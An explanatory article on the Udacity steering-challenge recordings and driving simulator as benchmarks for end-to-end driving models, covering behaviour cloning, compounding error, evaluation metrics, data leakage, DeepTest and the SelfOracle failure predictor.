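# The Udacity driving datasets and the CARLA simulator as benchmarks for end-to-end driving models

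## What it means to test a driving model

An end-to-end driving model is a learned system that maps sensor data, mainly camera images, to steering, pedal commands or a planned path, without hand-built stages in between. Since 2016 researchers have scored such models on driving data from Udacity, an online-education company, and on tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. The usefulness of a score from either source depends on how the model learned to drive and what the test allows it to do.

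### End-to-end and modular systems

The older way of building a self-driving car divides the work into stages. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a modular system of this kind to run in the simulator they introduced in *CARLA*. Its perception stage used one neural network to label every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or something else, and a second network to judge whether an intersection was near. The planning stage used hand-written rules to switch between five modes (following the road, turning left, turning right, crossing an intersection and stopping for a hazard) and to set waypoints, the positions the car should pass through in the next moments. A controller converted the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. The team also trained an end-to-end model, a single network that took in the forward camera image and an instruction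 such as "turn left at the next intersection" and produced the steering, throttle and brake commands directly.

Engineers can inspect a modular system stage by stage and usually find the stage that failed when the car goes wrong, but the connections between stages cause problems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that engineers may tune a perception stage for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that its output discards information present in the original images. Errors also propagate from one stage to the next, as *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes. In an end-to-end model, training adjusts everything at once toward the final driving output, but failures are harder to trace.

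The term "end-to-end" has loosened over the years. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to driving outputs, even if the system uses learned intermediate representations of the scene, such as a view from above. Inputs may include lidar (laser ranging), radar, the car's own speed, maps and route instructions. Most recent research models output a trajectory, which a separate controller then follows. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that this kind of learning is replacing modular pipelines as the industry's main strategy, but it also names local road rules, interface design and driver education as bottlenecks that better models will not remove.

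Each part of a modular system has its own correct output, so a tester can check whether the perception stage found the pedestrian without moving a car. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) observe in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that testing part by part does not apply to models that go straight from images to commands. For these models, the tester can score only the driving output.

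### Behaviour cloning, step by step

Most end-to-end models learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the recorded actions of a driver. This driver is called the expert and may be a person or a program. The method is older than modern deep learning. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned from simulated road images in the late 1980s and then steered a real van along a 400-metre path through woods.

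The standard modern example is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Three cameras behind the windscreen (left, centre and right) filmed the road while a person drove, and the team recorded the steering from the car's internal data network at the same time. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because driving straight has an infinite radius, which would be useless as a training target. The inverse is zero for driving straight, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included extra curves so that the network would not be biased toward going straight.

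DAVE-2 itself is a convolutional network, a type that slides small learned filters across an image to pick out patterns such as edges. Its nine layers, with about 250,000 adjustable weights, reduce a camera frame to one number, the proposed value of 1/r. Training compares that number with the recorded command and shifts the weights so as to shrink the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

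Here aᵢ is the recorded command for frame i, âᵢ is the network's output, and n is the number of frames. The early layers learned to respond to the outline of the road with steering as the only training signal, without labels for lanes or road edges.

However, a network trained only on recordings of good driving will slowly drift off the road. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the data contain few examples of a car that has strayed and must come back. The team used the side cameras to supply such examples. A frame from the left camera looks much like what the centre camera would record if the whole car had moved left, so the team paired these frames with a command that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. To simulate other shifts, as well as rotations, software warped the image from the nearest camera as if everything below the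 horizon lay on flat ground. This distorted cars, poles and buildings. In 2016 the team did not think the distortions were a big problem for training, but they encountered them again in 2019.

On the road, the finished network used only the centre camera. During a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, the team counted each human takeover as six seconds of lost autonomy, so ten takeovers in ten minutes gave a score of 90%. By the same measure, a score of 98% would mean twelve takeovers an hour.

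Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that later versions averaged about 500 km of highway between takeovers with a single front camera, up from about 10 km in early versions. By then the network output a trajectory instead of a steering angle, because the path that a given angle produces depends on the vehicle and on the surface and slope of the road.

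### Why small mistakes grow

Ordinary machine learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A model trained to imitate an expert driver breaks this assumption because its commands affect the images it receives next. If it steers slightly too far left on a bend, the next image shows the road from a position the expert was rarely in. The model has few training examples from that position, so its next command is more likely to be wrong and to take the car somewhere even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error.

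Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard bound. Let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the expert's choice at any one step, measured in situations that the expert visited, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. If a mistake had no influence on what came next, one would expect about Tε mistakes. But a single mistake can strand the clone in unfamiliar situations for all the steps that remain, up to T of them, and so the worst case multiplies by T again:

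J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total expected penalty over a drive in which each step adds at most 1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit on the extra penalty. Some problems reach this limit, but the theorem doesn't imply that driving on an ordinary road is one of them.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" demonstrates the effect in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A simple controller learned from a human player's laps. Training on more of these laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned nothing about recovery from them. In the paper's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner drives and the expert supplies the right steering for each situation the learner gets into. Those pairs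 are added to the training data for the next round. With about one lap of new data per round, the kart had stopped falling off after fifteen rounds.

Newer theory gives a worse worst case for steering, because steering is continuous rather than a choice among a few options. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple clone's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign, whereas with discrete choices the growth is at most polynomial. It also proves that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, collecting more exploratory data of this kind and having the model commit to a short run of actions at a time. NVIDIA's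 shifted images look like an ad hoc version of the first remedy, and 500 km between takeovers suggests that good data can limit compounding error, at least on highways.

Compounding error is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in testing. Changes in the car's surroundings can also cause it. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, NVIDIA's team trained PilotNet on recordings they had made of the course in the rain. The car drove worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, but not the road itself, the car failed to stay in its lanes, and the team had to retrain PilotNet on the spot.

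### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Tests of driving models differ above all in whether the model's output changes what it sees next. In open-loop evaluation it never does, because the images are recorded in advance. The tester compares each output with what the expert did at that moment. Steering error is measured as the MSE defined above, its square root (RMSE), or the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones of the same total size, so two models can rank differently under different metrics.

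In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives a real or simulated car. Each command moves the car, and the next image comes from its new position. The tester records events such as the car leaving its lane, hitting something or reaching its destination. Some researchers, including Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call this online testing and call open-loop evaluation offline testing.

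Open-loop tests are quick, cheap and easy to repeat, and anyone with the recordings can run them. However, they don't show how errors compound. However bad the model's output is, the next recorded frame puts it back where the expert was, so, as Ul Haq and colleagues stress, errors never accumulate. Guan and colleagues also point out that a recording holds one driver's choice among several that may have been just as good. A model will score lower, for example, if it gives a parked van more room than the human did.

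NVIDIA's 2016 simulator tested the network in a closed loop using real footage. It played recorded video but warped each frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered. If the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The method works only near the path that the human drove, because the cameras recorded only the views from that path.

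### Why researchers turn to simulators

The most convincing closed-loop test would put the model in a real car on public roads, but few research groups can do that. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that equipping and running even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and that one car will not meet enough of the rare situations that matter. Some of those situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. NVIDIA's group had a large company behind it but still waited a year for a car that a computer could steer, and it kept a safety driver ready to take over throughout its road tests. Better models also take longer to test. If a model averages 500 km between takeovers, a team must drive about 10,000 km to see twenty of them, and the weather and traffic will have changed before the team tests the next model.

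A simulator removes these obstacles and also provides privileged information, meaning exact facts, such as the positions of all vehicles, that the program has because it created the scene and that a real car's sensors cannot supply. Researchers use this information to detect collisions and, very often, to build the expert. Codevilla and colleagues collected 80 hours of driving from an automated expert that had the exact map and the exact position of every car and pedestrian. In a tenth of the data, they disturbed its driving to obtain examples of recovery. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a teacher network on a true overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a student network to copy the teacher using only a camera image, its speed and a route command, so the student owes much of its skill to privileged information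 it never receives. An expert with privileged information can also teach badly. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, the student's camera shows no reason to brake.

A model that drives well in a simulator may not drive well in a physical vehicle. This difference in performance is called the sim-to-real gap, and it has been a problem since the field began. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that differences between synthetic and real road images often led to poor driving.

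NVIDIA's experience is more unsettling because its simulator used real video. In mid-2019, the distance between failures kept rising in simulation while the car became less stable on the road. Bojarski and colleagues traced the problem to the distortions caused by treating the ground as flat when shifting images. These distortions left subtle traces of how far each image had been shifted, and the network had learned to steer by them. This kept the virtual car close to the human driver's path and improved its score, but camera images from a real drive contain no such traces. To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, with the driver near the left edge of the lane and then near the right. An unaffected network should take the same line in both simulations. On a scale from 0% for no influence to 100% for fully copying the human's offset, their networks often scored above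 50%. Training on lane centres marked by hand, instead of on the driver's path, reduced the figure to below 5%, and the cars drove well again.

The names of the benchmarks can also mislead. "Udacity" refers to two sources of data. The first is a set of recordings from a real car, with its human driver's steering, which Udacity released for a challenge in 2016. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) uses this set. The second is a simple simulator, released in 2017, in which users record their own driving and test their own models. CARLA is a simulator on which researchers have built many separate tests.

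## The 2016 Udacity steering challenge and its road recordings

In 2016 Udacity set out to build an open-source self-driving car with the public's help. In the project's code repository, *Self-Driving Car* (2016), Udacity explained that ordinary volunteer contributions were too risky for a two-ton vehicle. It divided the work into prize challenges so that it could test code before running it in the car. The second challenge was to predict steering from camera images. Entrants trained a model on recordings of a person driving, then ran it on a separate test recording, and the model with the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) won.

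RMSE is in the same unit as the steering angle, but it weights large errors heavily. A model that is off by 10 degrees in one frame out of every twenty and perfect in the rest has an RMSE of 2.2 degrees but a mean absolute error of only 0.5 degrees.

### The car and the drives

The car appears to have been a Lincoln MKZ, based on the message types listed for one of the drives on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Three cameras near the rear-view mirror recorded 640-by-480-pixel images at 20 frames a second. The car also logged its steering angle, steering-wheel torque, speed and GPS position. Some later drives added lidar, which Udacity did not allow in the steering challenge.

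Udacity published the drives in batches, most of which are still available in Academic Torrents' *Self Driving Cars* collection. The first two were a sunny drive of under 13 minutes on 29 September 2016 and an overcast drive of 59 minutes on 3 October. Three hours of daytime highway and city driving followed on 10 October. On 20 October the car made two trips, about 3.4 hours in all, between Udacity's office and San Francisco along El Camino Real. Udacity told entrants that the test drives would take place on this road and that the test set would include images from only the centre camera. A drive on 7 November ran from an overcast evening into the night.

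The repository and several early releases carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material. Academic Torrents lists no licence for the challenge's training and test files.

Udacity's *Challenges 2 & 3*, a release of training data from El Camino Real, comes with a warning that the left and centre cameras were accidentally swapped. A user who misses the warning will train on images from the left of the windscreen and test on images from the middle without correcting the steering for the difference, which could easily spoil the result.

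### Twenty-eight minutes or six hours

The amount of data behind a "Udacity" result varies widely. Du and colleagues list five training clips of 221, 791, 99, 212 and 371 seconds, which total 1,694 seconds, or about 28 minutes. At 20 frames a second, that should give about 33,900 frames, but they count 101,397 training images.

The three cameras account for the difference. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) lists 33,808 frames for the release that Udacity named Ch2_002. Three cameras would produce three times as many images, or 101,424, which is within 27 of Du and colleagues' figure. Their count of 5,615 test images is likewise within one of the 5,614 frames in the test recording, Ch2_001, which lasts 4 minutes and 41 seconds.

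Chi and Mu trained on much more. They combined Ch2_002 with the three-hour release of 10 October and the El Camino release with the swapped cameras, for a total of 404,916 frames from the centre camera, or about 5.6 hours. The El Camino release alone supplied over a third of the total. Both teams tested on the same recording but trained on different data. Other researchers have treated the data as an established benchmark. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018), for example, calls it one of the two standard benchmarks for steering and uses it in clips of ten frames as input to a network.

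Udacity also released a separate set of images for object detection, the task of finding and labelling cars, pedestrians and other objects. This set does not affect steering scores, and its labels are poor. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, checked 15,000 of the images by hand and found problems in 4,986, including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians.

### What the steering numbers measure

Du and colleagues write that NVIDIA's DAVE-2 system generated the Udacity data and that the labels are therefore inverse turning radii, 1/r. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022), a later paper with a similar title, says the data is the same set that NVIDIA collected. Both statements are almost certainly wrong. NVIDIA gathered its recordings mainly in New Jersey and other eastern and midwestern states, while Udacity drove its own car in California in autumn 2016.

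The labels are also too large to be inverse radii. A model that always predicts zero has an RMSE of 0.2076 on the test recording, so 0.2076 is the typical size of a label. If the labels were 1/r with r in metres, the typical turning radius would be 4.8 metres, which is tighter than most cars can turn and far too tight for ordinary driving.

Udacity recorded its drives with ROS, the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software. Users take the steering angle from a ROS message of type *SteeringReport*, which gives the steering-wheel angle in radians. One radian is 57.3 degrees, so the typical label is about 12 degrees of steering-wheel rotation. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues could find no stated unit, so in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) they took a value of 1 to mean 25 degrees.

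### The scores

The main results on the test recording are below. "NVIDIA's network" means each team's own trained copy of the DAVE-2 design.

| Model | RMSE (radians) | Degrees of steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.2076 | 11.9 |
| NVIDIA's network, trained by Chi and Mu | 0.1604 | 9.2 |
| 3D convolutions with memory (Du, Guo and Simpson) | 0.1123 | 6.4 |
| NVIDIA's network, trained by Du, Guo and Simpson | 0.0986 | 5.6 |
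| Pretrained ResNet50 (Du, Guo and Simpson) | 0.0709 | 4.1 |
| Deep Steering (Chi and Mu) | 0.0637 | 3.6 |
| Komanda, private score | 0.0512 | 2.9 |
| Komanda, public score | 0.0483 | 2.8 |

Komanda won the challenge. Contests like this usually show entrants their score on one part of the test data (the public score) and withhold their score on the rest so that nobody can tune a model to it. Komanda's two scores are close, which suggests that it had not merely fitted the public part.

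The zero-steering baseline, a program that never turns the wheel, has an RMSE of about 0.21, so a score below 0.1 is less impressive than it seems. NVIDIA's network roughly halved the baseline error in one team's tests but cut it by less than a quarter in Chi and Mu's, even though Chi and Mu had twelve times as much driving to train on. They used smaller images and different training settings, and either could explain the worse result. A published score therefore depends on a team's implementation as well as the network's design.

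The original entries were hard to reproduce. Ul Haq and colleagues ran published copies of three models from the challenge, which they later tested in a simulator as well. Komanda's error was 0.058, up from the reported 0.048, and the error of Chauffeur, another leading entry, rose from 0.058 to 0.092. They attributed the increases to differences in software versions, which Udacity had not recorded. The third model, Autumn, had no score on the final leaderboard, but its error of 0.049 was lower than the other two models' errors in the rerun.

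The degrees in the table refer to the steering wheel, which in an ordinary car turns roughly fifteen degrees for each degree at the front tyres. An error of 2.8 degrees therefore turns the tyres by about 0.2 degrees. If the error stayed in one direction, the car would still drift more than a metre sideways within 50 metres, but small errors to left and right would largely cancel out. RMSE does not distinguish these cases because it ignores the direction and order of the errors.

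### Past frames and the previous angle

Du and colleagues' best model, ResNet50, processed one image at a time. They started with a version already trained to classify everyday photographs from the large ImageNet collection, kept the first 45 of its 175 layers fixed because these detect general features such as edges, and retrained the rest on steering. The model would have placed fourth in the challenge, which had already closed.

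Komanda and Chauffeur also use information from earlier frames. Chauffeur extracts features from each image with a convolutional network and passes them to an LSTM, a network layer with a memory that it updates at every step. The LSTM takes in features from the previous 100 frames, or five seconds of driving. Komanda has the same two parts, but its convolutions are three-dimensional, so each filter covers a patch of the image over several successive frames and can respond to motion as well as shape.

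Deep Steering combines these ideas with the car's recent state. It takes 15 consecutive frames, and the filters in its first layer cover 16 by 16 pixels across three frames. A convolutional LSTM, whose memory keeps the layout of the image, carries information forward through the clip. The network condenses the result into 128 numbers and appends its predictions of speed, torque and steering angle from the previous step. All 131 numbers enter a second LSTM, and the network predicts the three quantities again. During training, steering errors count ten times as much as errors in speed or torque.

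The previous angle is useful because steering changes little between camera frames. If a driver turns the wheel at 20 degrees a second, which is brisk for following a lane, the angle changes by only one degree from one frame to the next. A program that ignored the road and repeated the driver's last recorded angle would therefore be off by about one degree, compared with nearly three for Komanda. Deep Steering receives its own last prediction, which may be wrong, so it cannot score this well by copying. A network that received the driver's true previous angle could score this well while learning almost nothing about the road, and its low error would not indicate how well it could steer from its own past outputs.

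Chi and Mu measured how much each part contributed by removing it. RMSE rose from 0.0637 to 0.0729 without the feedback of previous predictions, and to 0.0697 without the convolutional LSTM. It rose most, to 0.1003, without a connection that carried fine visual detail, such as road edges, past the first layer to the end of the network. Memory therefore helped less than fine visual detail. Similarly, Du and colleagues' own network with 3D convolutions and an LSTM did worse than the single-image ResNet50, although they had too little computing power to train a large version.

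Memory may matter more for comfort than for the score. When Chi and Mu plotted the predictions of VGG-16, a large single-image network, the steering jumped from frame to frame. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) points out that neither RMSE nor mean absolute error measures how steady the steering is.

### How much the test recording can show

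The 5,614 test frames come from less than five minutes of one drive, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a single bend can decide a ranking. Chi and Mu improved Deep Steering from 0.0637 to 0.0609 by training it partly on mirrored images. Two seconds of driving in which one version was 13 degrees off and the other was perfect would account for the whole difference.

Most driving in the recordings is also close to straight. When Chi and Mu kept only frames with at least 12 degrees of steering and their neighbouring frames, the training set shrank from 404,916 frames to 67,714. A model can therefore be right most of the time without learning much about bends. However, the model trained on the smaller set did worse on the test, with an RMSE of 0.0945.

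The test images show only sunny conditions, so a low score is not evidence that a model can handle rain, snow or darkness. Udacity also published overcast and night drives, so the common description of its data as clear daytime driving fits the challenge set better than the whole collection.

The models also received no instruction about where to go. Codevilla and colleagues describe the data as recordings of lane following, for which an image is usually enough to determine the steering. At a junction or before a lane change, the correct steering for the same image can differ depending on where the driver plans to go. Udacity advised anyone using its November drive for the steering challenge to cut out the lane changes and stops. This removes the ambiguity from the data, but it leaves a model with no way to follow a route.

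Learning to recover from drifting also doesn't improve a model's score on the test, because the car in a recording is always where the human driver put it. NVIDIA had used its side cameras to teach DAVE-2 to return to the middle of the lane. When Du and colleagues added side-camera images to the training of ResNet50, its error on their validation data (frames set aside to check progress during training) was 0.17, compared with 0.0775 for their final model. They had trained for only a short time, however, and the corrected steering angles may have been poor.

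Validation data can also mislead if a researcher assigns frames to training and validation at random, because a validation frame will usually have a training frame from a twentieth of a second earlier or later. The model can then score well by remembering the near-copy, which is known as leakage. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* criticises a split of this kind in work on Comma.ai's driving dataset and reserves whole videos for testing instead. Chi and Mu drew 5% of their Udacity training data at random for validation. This leakage does not affect their test score, because the test recording was a separate drive, but the validation score they used to choose the best version of the model was probably too favourable.

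Du and colleagues seem to have avoided putting near-copies of the same frames in both the training and validation data. They report only an 80/20 split, but always predicting zero gives an RMSE of 0.2716 on their training data and 0.2130 on their validation data. A random split of so many frames would have put nearly the same mix of bends in both parts and made the two figures almost equal. Their ResNet50 also scored 0.0212 in training and 0.0775 in validation, and near-copies would have hidden that gap.

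### The recordings in 2025 and 2026

Udacity has since marked its repository as deprecated. People still download the files, but in small numbers. In June 2026, the page for Udacity (2016), the smallest of the early releases, showed 20 downloads over ten days. The data remains suitable for teaching, trying out a steering network on a modest computer, and checking results from the years when it was a standard benchmark.

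The challenge is a poor match for current research models, most of which output a trajectory instead of a steering angle. The test recording contains steering angles and centre-camera images but no speed or GPS position, so it does not directly show the path these models should have planned.

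## The Udacity simulator since 2017

Udacity's simulator allows closed-loop tests, which its road recordings do not, but the simulated world is very simple. Udacity built the simulator in Unity, a game engine, so that students on its self-driving car course could practise behaviour cloning. The first version dates from December 2016. Udacity released the source code in February 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017), and the MIT licence lets anyone change it.

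The simulator has two tracks, one beside a lake and one through a jungle. The jungle track is much harder because it has slopes and sharp turns, as Towards Data Science's *Teaching Cars To Drive Using Deep Learning* explains. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, show how to build new tracks from ready-made pieces of road. The simulator records a person's driving in training mode and lets a model drive in autonomous mode.

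### One control cycle

The simulator exchanges messages with a separate driving program that runs the model. The simulator sends the view from the car's centre camera, along with the current steering angle, throttle and speed. The driving program crops and shrinks the image to the network's input size (66 by 200 pixels for NVIDIA's design) and passes it to the network, which returns a number between −1 and 1. The simulator converts this number to a front-wheel angle of up to 25 degrees left or right. A simple rule sets the throttle, which many users keep constant. MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab*, a class exercise, fixes the car's speed so that the network only controls the steering. The simulator then moves the car and sends the next image.

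The car keeps moving while the network computes. At the default top speed of 30 miles an hour and about twelve images a second, it travels more than a metre between images, so a slow network steers using an outdated image. A student who compared two networks in the Towards Data Science article *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity's Driving Simulator* had this problem when testing the larger one on a laptop, and had to shrink both the network and its input images. Udacity warned students that a model may drive well on one computer and fail on another.

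### What the simulator records

For each moment of driving, the simulator saves three 320×160-pixel images from cameras at the left, centre and right of the car. A log file lists the image names with the steering, throttle, brake and speed.

Udacity also supplied a sample recording of 8,036 moments with three images each, or 24,108 images in total, all from the lake track. At ten moments a second, that is about 13 minutes of driving. The car drives counter-clockwise, so the steering data is biased toward one side, according to a student project on Ecosyste.ms. Users often correct this by mirroring images and reversing the sign of the steering. Driving with a keyboard also makes the steering jump between values instead of changing gradually. The student who wrote in Towards Data Science found such jumps even in Udacity's sample and smoothed the steering before training.

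Many people record their own data instead. *Udacity Self-driving Cars NanoDegree Project 3* (2017) describes a student who deliberately used only 2,700 images, while a research team using the simulator for safety testing recorded 124,638. Users also choose their own steering corrections for the side cameras. MIT AlphaPilot adds or subtracts 0.2 (5 degrees), and the student in Towards Data Science used 0.25. Two networks "trained on Udacity simulator data" may therefore have learned from very different examples.

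### The one-lap test

The course required a model that could drive a full lap of the lake track without leaving the road, and this became the usual test. The test is closed-loop, so a model that drifts will leave the road unless it recovers.

A model can complete a lap while weaving between the edges of the road, so lap completion doesn't show whether it drives smoothly. A model can also complete a lap by memorising the track if it trained there. MIT AlphaPilot points out that images with more distinct detail make it easier for a network to memorise the right steering for each point on a course.

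Driving on the other track is a better test of what a model has learned. The student in Towards Data Science trained NVIDIA's network and a much larger one, with nearly 4.3 million weights, on Udacity's sample data from the lake track. Both managed to drive on the second track as well. NVIDIA's network performed better there, though the larger one drove slightly more smoothly. The student concluded that the data and the ways of altering it mattered more than the network's design. This is weak evidence, because the student also used performance on the second track to choose settings, so it was not a fully independent test.

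A perfect lap tests very little of what driving involves. The road has no other traffic, pedestrians, junctions or signals. Each track is a loop, so the model never has to choose a route, and with a fixed throttle it never has to decide when to brake. Udacity added some of these elements to separate simulators for later parts of the course. The notes in Udacity's *Releases* describe one that counted the miles a car drove without an incident, with a pass mark of 4.32 miles, and another that included traffic lights. In research papers, "the Udacity simulator" usually refers to the lap-driving program.

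### Steering error on private recordings

Udacity set no official test recording for the simulator and kept no leaderboard. Researchers usually report steering error on recordings they made themselves, and which frames they keep can change the score more than which model they test.

Zhang (2022), in *Algorithms of Real-Time Navigation and Control of Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, collected 17,592 frames, most with zero steering. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean steering value was −0.009 and the standard deviation was 0.204. Zhang balanced the data by keeping at most 200 frames from each group with similar steering, which left 1,199 images for training and 300 for validation. The trained network's mean squared error was about 0.05.

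Always predicting the mean would give an MSE of 0.042 on the full recording, which is the square of the standard deviation. An MSE of 0.05 would therefore be poor on those frames, but it may be good on the balanced frames, where bends make up a larger share and constant steering would do worse. For example, a model that is perfect on straights and off by 0.2 on every bend has an MSE of 0.004 if a tenth of the frames show bends. Removing straight frames until half of the remaining frames show bends raises the same model's MSE to 0.02. Balancing can still help training by reducing the bias toward going straight.

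Zhang split the frames at random, so leakage may have lowered the validation error. Holding back whole laps would reduce the leakage but not eliminate it, because each lap of a track passes the same bends. Zhang reports that the network drove in the simulator without a collision, which is better evidence of how well it drives than the MSE.

Scores from the simulator and the road recordings aren't comparable even when both are given as RMSE. In the simulator, an RMSE of 0.05 is 1.25 degrees at the front wheels. In the road recordings, it is 0.05 radians at the steering wheel, or about 0.2 degrees at the front wheels.

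### DeepTest and altered images

Software-testing researchers wanted to find conditions that would make driving models fail. The road recordings were an obvious source of images, but they contained no crashes, and nobody had recorded the right steering for the same road in fog or rain. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, solved the second problem by altering images from the recordings. Adding rain to a picture doesn't move the road, so the steering should stay roughly the same. Testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. DeepTest counts an error when a model's steering for an altered image breaks this rule:

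(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ is the human driver's steering for the original image, θ′ is the model's steering for the altered image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, and a larger value allows larger errors.

The alterations included blur, fog, rain, small rotations and changes in brightness. To choose combinations, DeepTest measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond above a set level to at least one test image. It kept combinations that activated new units. In the image-processing part of Chauffeur, 100 original images activated 46% of the units, and the altered images from the search activated 88%. The team argued that coverage is a good guide because it varies with steering. The correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for one model but only about −0.1 for the other two.

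With λ set to 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors across Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in the Udacity challenge. They checked the errors by hand and judged the steering safe in 130 of them. Rambo made 4,112 of the errors, almost two-thirds, in fog. The count also depends heavily on λ. Rain produced 6,133 errors when λ was 1, 741 when it was 5 and 63 when it was 10. The totals are therefore more useful for finding weak spots, such as Rambo's trouble with fog, than for measuring how unsafe a model is.

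The size of the error the rule allowed is also unclear. The team lists Chauffeur's published MSE as 0.06, but this is almost certainly its RMSE, which was 0.058 in the challenge. A true MSE of 0.06 would be worse than that of a program that never steers, which scores 0.043 on the challenge's test recording. With a λ of 5, the rule allowed errors of up to 31 degrees at the steering wheel if the team used 0.06, or about 8 degrees if they used its square.

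Training on DeepTest's images also seemed to help. After the team retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, its listed error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. However, the team chose the training and test images at random from the same altered recording, so many test images probably had near-copies in the training set.

A more basic objection is that these are errors on single frames, not crashes. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) argues that the best steering angle for a new situation is usually unknown, and that nobody can say in advance how large a deviation counts as a failure. The important question is whether a chain of inaccurate outputs takes the car off the road. One bad output lasts a twentieth of a second at the recordings' frame rate, and the next may correct it, but in fog a model may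 repeat the same mistake for many consecutive frames. Later studies directly compared errors on single images with driving failures.

### SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues used Udacity's simulator to test SelfOracle, a tool that monitors the camera images while a model drives and is meant to warn of failures before they happen. Testing it required many failures, as well as runs on the same track with and without bad weather, and a simulator can provide both cheaply. The team added a mountain track, a day and night cycle, rain, snow and fog. They also added software that detected when the car hit something or left the road and then put it back, so one test run could continue through many failures without anyone restarting it.

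SelfOracle is based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The team trained the autoencoder on images from normal laps. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar a scene is by the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. It averages this difference over several recent frames so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

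To set the alarm threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive and lopsided data, to the differences recorded during normal driving. They placed the threshold so that only a chosen share of the curve, such as 5%, lay above it. SelfOracle therefore needs no crash examples for training, and it can work with any driving model because it doesn't use the model's internals.

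The team trained three driving models (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) until they could complete several laps of each track in normal conditions. Each model then drove two laps of each of the three tracks in eight conditions, one normal and seven altered, for 72 runs in total. An alarm counted as a success only if it came during a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure, which would leave time to react.

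| Result for SelfOracle's best overall version | Threshold set for 5% false alarms | Threshold set for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% of windows | 0.2% of windows |
| False alarms in altered conditions | 12% of windows | 5% of windows |
| Share of alarms in altered conditions that were right | 28% | 32% |

Stocco and colleagues report the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in their introduction, but their detailed results show that the two figures come from different thresholds. At the threshold that gives 77%, the false-alarm rate is 4.6%. With three-second windows, that means roughly one false alarm a minute in ordinary driving, which few drivers would accept. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses 44% of the failures.

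Almost three-quarters of the alarms in altered conditions were false, even at the looser threshold. Some of these alarms may still have been reasonable, because an alarm in thick fog counts as false whenever the car gets through, even if slowing down would have been wise. SelfOracle also predicted far more failures than the input check from DeepRoad, another testing tool, which predicted 33% with a similar rate of false alarms. The team wrote its own version of DeepRoad's check because the original code was not available.

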